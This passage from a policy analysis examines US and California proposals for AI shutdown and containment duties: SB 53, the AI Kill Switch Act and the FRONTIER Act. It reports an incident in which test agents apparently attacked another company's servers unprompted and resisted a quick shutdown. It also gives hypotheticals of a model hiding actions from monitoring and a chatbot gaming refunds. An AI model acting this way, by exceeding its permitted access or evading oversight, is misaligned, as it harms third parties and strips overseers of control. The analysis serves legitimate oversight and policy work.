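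This also explains why none of these laws has emergency levels. SB 53 mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds", but those tiers measure a model's capability. A model that could help someone build a weapon stays in the same tier whether it is idle or attacking a hospital, so responders can't use its tier to decide what to do that day.

Exercises are lacking partly because legislators dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which leaves inspectors little basis for testing how quickly they can do it. CSIS notes that this requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, and that none of the newer state bills contains it. CSIS describes safety frameworks in general as including measures to "rapidly intervene when risk reaches unacceptable levels", but SB 53 does not require this, so a developer could comply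 with it while intervening slowly.

Joint planning is missing because an AI developer has no obvious local authority to plan with. California and Illinois have each taken a first step by choosing an emergency agency to receive reports, but receiving reports does not ensure that anyone plans with them. The county around West, Texas, had the fertilizer company's reports on file, and no one had turned them into instructions for the fire crews.

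### SB 53's first year

The attack on Hugging Face tested SB 53 six months after the law took effect. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI among the companies subject to the law, so OpenAI had to have a framework that described how it responded to critical safety incidents. Yet its staff had no clear rule about stopping a test when agents behaved strangely. The law might have improved OpenAI's preparations in ways that outsiders can't see, but it did not ensure that the company had such a basic rule.

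Singer and colleagues reviewed SB 53 in November 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They observe that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented incidents, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They see the law's purpose as giving policymakers evidence for better rules, and call it a critical first step that others should follow.

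The writing group also finds that California still has important choices to make about how the law works, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Both choices matter for emergencies. An office that treats every report as a research record, for example, may file an urgent one with the rest. The state also needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it needs more capable evaluators. One member of the group has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the group has useful knowledge of both industry and government but is not fully independent of either.

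If the law is meant to produce evidence, its first year had mixed results. Most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from a victim, from Reuters or from reports that developers published themselves. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had predicted something similar. It pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. However, developers' reports to the state are confidential, so officials may have learned more than the public. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries, which should show whether developers are using the reporting system at all.

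The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November under public nuisance law rather than the newer SB 53, the state's AI safety law. He wanted court orders as well as money, and the only penalties in SB 53 are fines. The state evidently did not find everything it needed in SB 53.

The laws seem to have influenced what companies publish. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law. If every developer follows the statute's headings, officials can compare the documents more easily, but each developer may write only as much about emergencies as those seven words require.

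### Who should decide what a plan contains?

*Trust but Verify* takes its title and approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this approach: lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

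The history of deployment controls supports this argument. If a legislator had copied O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 framework into law, every developer might have had to pay for ways to block customers' accounts. Those controls would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents in July 2026. There is also no agreed standard for how quickly a developer should be able to find every copy of a model. A time limit chosen now could be too strict for some systems and far too lenient for others.

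Much of an emergency plan doesn't depend on the state of AI research. A developer can write down who may stop a model, whom to call at a government agency and where every copy runs. It can also record when it last tried a shutdown and how long that took. This information would have been as useful in 2023 as in 2026. Developers could have written all this down without a law requiring it, but OpenAI announced rules on who may pause an activity only after its agents had attacked another company.

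American nuclear regulators took the flexible approach to emergency planning for two decades, until the Three Mile Island accident. They learned a good deal in that time about which accidents to plan for, but they could have required basic measures, such as working telephone numbers, in the first year.

In November 2026, the experts advising California's governor recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, strongly supports the proposals but stresses that none of them is law yet.

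A legislature could also take a middle course, modelled on the Seveso directive, a European chemical law that sets the headings of every internal emergency plan and lets each operator fill in the details. Developers could then choose their own technical controls, but could not submit a plan that names nobody. However, staff could fill in the headings with text copied from another company, as the oil companies did in the Gulf of Mexico. Officials would have to call the listed phone numbers and time a shutdown to check the entries.

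## Proposed shutdown and containment duties for AI developers

After 2024, state legislators stopped asking developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The idea returned in 2026, in bills before Congress and in a plan from the California governor who had vetoed a bill containing it. The new proposals combine a duty for developers to prepare for a shutdown with a power for officials to order one. They generally describe the order in more detail than the preparation, even though an order achieves little if the developer hasn't prepared.

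### The clause in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It would also have required a written safety and security protocol, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer could still have released the model's weights.

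Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticised it for selecting models by size and cost instead of by how people use them, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived the kill switch he had rejected.

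### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules for the companies that earn the most from advanced AI. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

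- stop the system from processing requests
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term close to the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper. Its steps include slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Because the department would only have to consider these steps, the final rule might contain just the four basic controls.

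The bill does not require a company to use any of these controls on its own initiative. It also sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. The department does not have to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build their controls up to three months before they see the standards. If a company finds a technical defect that would put it in violation, it can avoid the violation by fixing the defect within 30 days, so a developer could run a model for a month with a stop control it knows is broken.

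### From incident to order

A "covered incident" includes an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

Suppose a company sells a model that handles billing and appointments for hospitals. On Monday its staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from their monitoring software. The company has 15 days to report this but does so the same afternoon.

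The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. On Wednesday at 10:00 the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred and orders the company to stop the model from changing appointments. Billing can continue, because the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

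The company must comply as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the department that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or another forensic review.

The company has until 10:00 on Friday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

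The verification step is one of the best parts of the bill, because a company can confirm a shutdown in good faith and still be wrong, as OpenAI's teams were in July. It would be better to discover such a mistake in a drill, but the bill requires the department to verify a shutdown only after it has ordered one.

### Would the act have covered Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face helped prompt the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Anadolu Agency reaches a similar conclusion, more cautiously.

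The government could have countered that an agent with administrator rights on another company's servers is clearly not in a controlled environment, which the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were still working on the test, and that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, need not be controlled. This dispute might have remained unresolved while the agents were running.

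The bill may cover OpenAI's prototype even though the company had not released it, a fact Broadband Breakfast treats as a second obstacle. The bill makes offering a system to others part of the definition of a covered company, but defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing used to develop it. On a literal reading, OpenAI could be a covered company because of the products it sells, and its prototype would then be a covered technology. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

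Excluding tests makes sense because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour under safe conditions, and they would do less of it if every success counted as an emergency. But that reason no longer applies once the behaviour reaches somebody else's computers. Congress could specify that, for the purposes of the act, a test ends when the system acts on a machine outside the test plan. This suggestion is based on the July incident and is not in the bill.

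Even with that change, the act would probably have done little to stop the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement earlier, but it didn't know whose model was responsible, so the Secretary would not have known which company to issue an order to.

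### California's plan

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, puts more emphasis on preparation. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

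The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols". Licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. These organizations would be in a good position to measure how long a shutdown takes and count the copies still running, but whether they did would depend on the standards.

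The 48-hour limit could have made a large difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited almost four weeks to tell the victim. California might have heard before the end of August if the state had also broadened its narrow definition of a reportable incident. The report recommends expanding incident reporting. But notifying California does not notify Australia, so California would need a rule for passing the news on.

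UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

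Accounts of the plan differ on when the state could step in. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that it would apply when the developer "cannot or will not" do so. Saxena's version covers more of the dangerous cases, but a developer that can't stop its system couldn't comply with an order to stop it, so the state would also need authority over the cloud companies that run copies of the system.

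None of this was law at the end of November. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill, and he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were not due back until 7 December, which left them little more than two weeks if the 30 days ran from his announcement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A few more weeks would be useful because much depends on details such as who counts as the developer and how an official proves that an order is genuine.

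### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer's safety framework to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, in nearly the same words as California's SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. That official could require every framework to state who may stop a model and how long a shutdown takes, but the bill doesn't mandate this, so developers might still be able to comply with a single paragraph.

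Several other provisions would close gaps in California's law:

- The theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened.
- The Under Secretary would receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions.
- Each large developer would have to register three points of contact, although the bill does not require any of them to be on call at night.

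The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this power covers models that a developer is still building or uses only internally. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

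A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for ending it.

Both federal bills might have missed the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the attack probably did not threaten 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act can apply to an incident with no casualties but excludes structured tests. The FRONTIER Act would still have required OpenAI to report the loss of control within three days of recognising it.

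The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organization. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. That is reasonable for a written report but far too long for an emergency warning, so the rule should require an immediate phone call and allow the written finding to follow.

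| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prepare | Controls to stop the system and restrict its users | Verified containment protocols and a demonstrated shutdown | A published framework that covers incident response and meets federal minimum requirements |
| Who can order a restriction | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | Secretary of Commerce |
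| What triggers the power | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long an order lasts | The bill sets no limit | Until the imminent danger has passed | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| How the developer can object | Ask the Secretary to reconsider; go to a federal appeals court | Ask a court to block the order | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; then federal court |

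### The case for a mandate

Lieu argues that AI is moving "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", so people need a reliable way to stop it. Moran thinks development should continue but that good stewardship includes keeping the ability to control what people build. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five groups that support Lieu and Moran's bill, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute.

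The events of 2026 support the duty to prepare for a shutdown more strongly than the power to order one. OpenAI took ten days to shut down its prototype because it lacked the tools and records to do it faster, not because it refused, and an official's order would not have created either. The power to order a shutdown is meant for a developer that could stop a system but delays because it would lose customers or its lead over a rival. No developer is known to have defied the government in this way in 2026, but a legislature should decide who may overrule a refusal before one occurs.

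Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed SB 1047 and has long argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models themselves. This approach works well when a criminal uses a model to commit fraud, because prosecutors can charge the criminal without restricting anyone else's access. It works less well when nobody chose the harmful use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, so the only way to regulate that "use" was to regulate how OpenAI ran and contained its model.

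### Vague triggers and political misuse

The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any unintended goal that a system pursues outside a test, and the specific examples that follow do not limit the definition. For example, if a shop's chatbot started promising refunds because that ends conversations faster, it would be pursuing a goal nobody intended. If the chatbot runs on a covered system, its operator might have to report a loss of control to Homeland Security.

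The reporting duty has no proportionality limit, so CISA could receive thousands of reports about refunds. Supporters can reply that any order must be proportionate, so a trivial incident would lead to a trivial order or none. Congress could delete the general phrase and keep the examples, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without authorization or gets access to its own weights. Investigators can usually confirm such events from records.

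Officials applying the FRONTIER Act's numerical threshold have to predict whether an incident will reach it, which makes the threshold less precise than it looks. In the first hours of a cyberattack, nobody knows whether it will injure 50 people. An official might therefore wait too long for certainty, or could dishonestly claim to foresee a disaster.

Political misuse is a serious worry, because an administration could use a minor incident to punish a company that had criticised it or refused it a contract. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would first appeal to the Secretary who had issued the order, which would have no end date. Even if a court later overturned the order, the company might already have lost its customers.

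The FRONTIER Act provides the best protection of the three, because its orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them. Expiry creates a small risk that a restriction on a dangerous model could lapse because an official missed a deadline. That risk seems worth taking, because renewing an order is easy if the danger is real. Homeland Security could work under the same rule without responding any more slowly in the first hours of an emergency.

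### False assurance and dependent users

"Kill switch" is a misleading name. The company would have to carry out the shutdown order, and, as Anadolu Agency points out, the bill would not create a single button in a government building. Neither the company nor the government could recall weights that somebody had stolen or downloaded. People who believe in the button may worry too little about theft and open release. Newsom warned of false security when he vetoed SB 1047, and that warning applies to his own plan if he promotes it as a kill switch.

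That objection is a good reason to describe shutdown controls accurately and test them regularly, but only a weak argument against having them. Controls can be useful even if they can't stop every failure. California's demonstrated shutdown is the best answer to the objection, because an official who has watched a company take three hours to find the last copy of its model is unlikely to think that shutdown is as simple as pressing a button.

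A shutdown order can itself cause an emergency for customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on a model. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses these concerns by requiring Homeland Security to consider, when it writes its rules, the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill requires the Secretary's orders to be proportionate only to the incident, not to the damage the shutdown would cause. The developer also doesn't have to notify users until after it receives the order, when a hospital without a fallback can do little to respond.

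California's "least restrictive" standard is better for users because officials would have to consider whether a smaller step would remove the threat. A law could also require developers to give the authorities a list of critical customers in advance, including how long each could manage without the model. Without that list, the Secretary would have to guess how serious the effects of a shutdown would be, such as whether it would close an emergency room.

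### The switch as a target

A control that can shut down a widely used model is an attractive target. A foreign government that seized it could disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the model without breaking into their systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would reduce this risk by leaving the control with the developer. The Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developer's servers, so someone who broke into the department's systems could not shut down a model from there.

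An attacker might still send a forged order. The bill does not require a way to authenticate orders or a second person's approval for a full shutdown, though the department could require both in its rules.

Keeping officials away from the controls also lets a company that is determined to disobey keep its model running for a while. This drawback seems acceptable, because a forced shutdown by people who don't know the system would often miss copies anyway, and a remote government switch would give attackers another way into every developer's systems.

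### Two governments, one model

Technology companies generally prefer a single national rule. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a patchwork of requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. Few of the 2025 bills would have let a state shut down a model, so these figures are better evidence about the general burden on companies than about emergency orders.

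In an emergency, state and federal officials may disagree about whether to stop a model. California might order a developer to shut one down while the Secretary of Commerce sees no imminent danger. If the developer can't separate its Californian users from the rest, a hospital in Ohio would lose service because of a decision by officials Ohioans did not elect. It is just as plausible that federal officials would decline to act for political reasons, leaving California as the only government willing to stop a dangerous system based there.

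As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The bar did not list emergency shutdown orders. California might therefore have kept a power to stop models while losing the 48-hour reports and independent tests it would use to decide when to stop them.

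On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws that protect the public better than the federal one would remain in force. Lieu also wants federal law to be a minimum, and Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework as that minimum. Trahan's office had not published the revised bill's full text by 29 November. Keeping stronger state laws would solve the information problem but not the conflict between orders. Congress could resolve that conflict by requiring federal and state governments to consult before either issues an order, or within hours of issuing it if there is no time beforehand.

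The federal bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that it came from the wrong department. Homeland Security would answer that its power depends on an incident that has already happened, not on an imminent risk. This question should be settled before an emergency, and a sentence in either bill could do that.

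The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although Lieu wanted to pass it before the new Congress began. He will have more influence in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier AI, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain because a Republican will still be president. California will not have a divided government, so the first working shutdown mandate may well come from a state.
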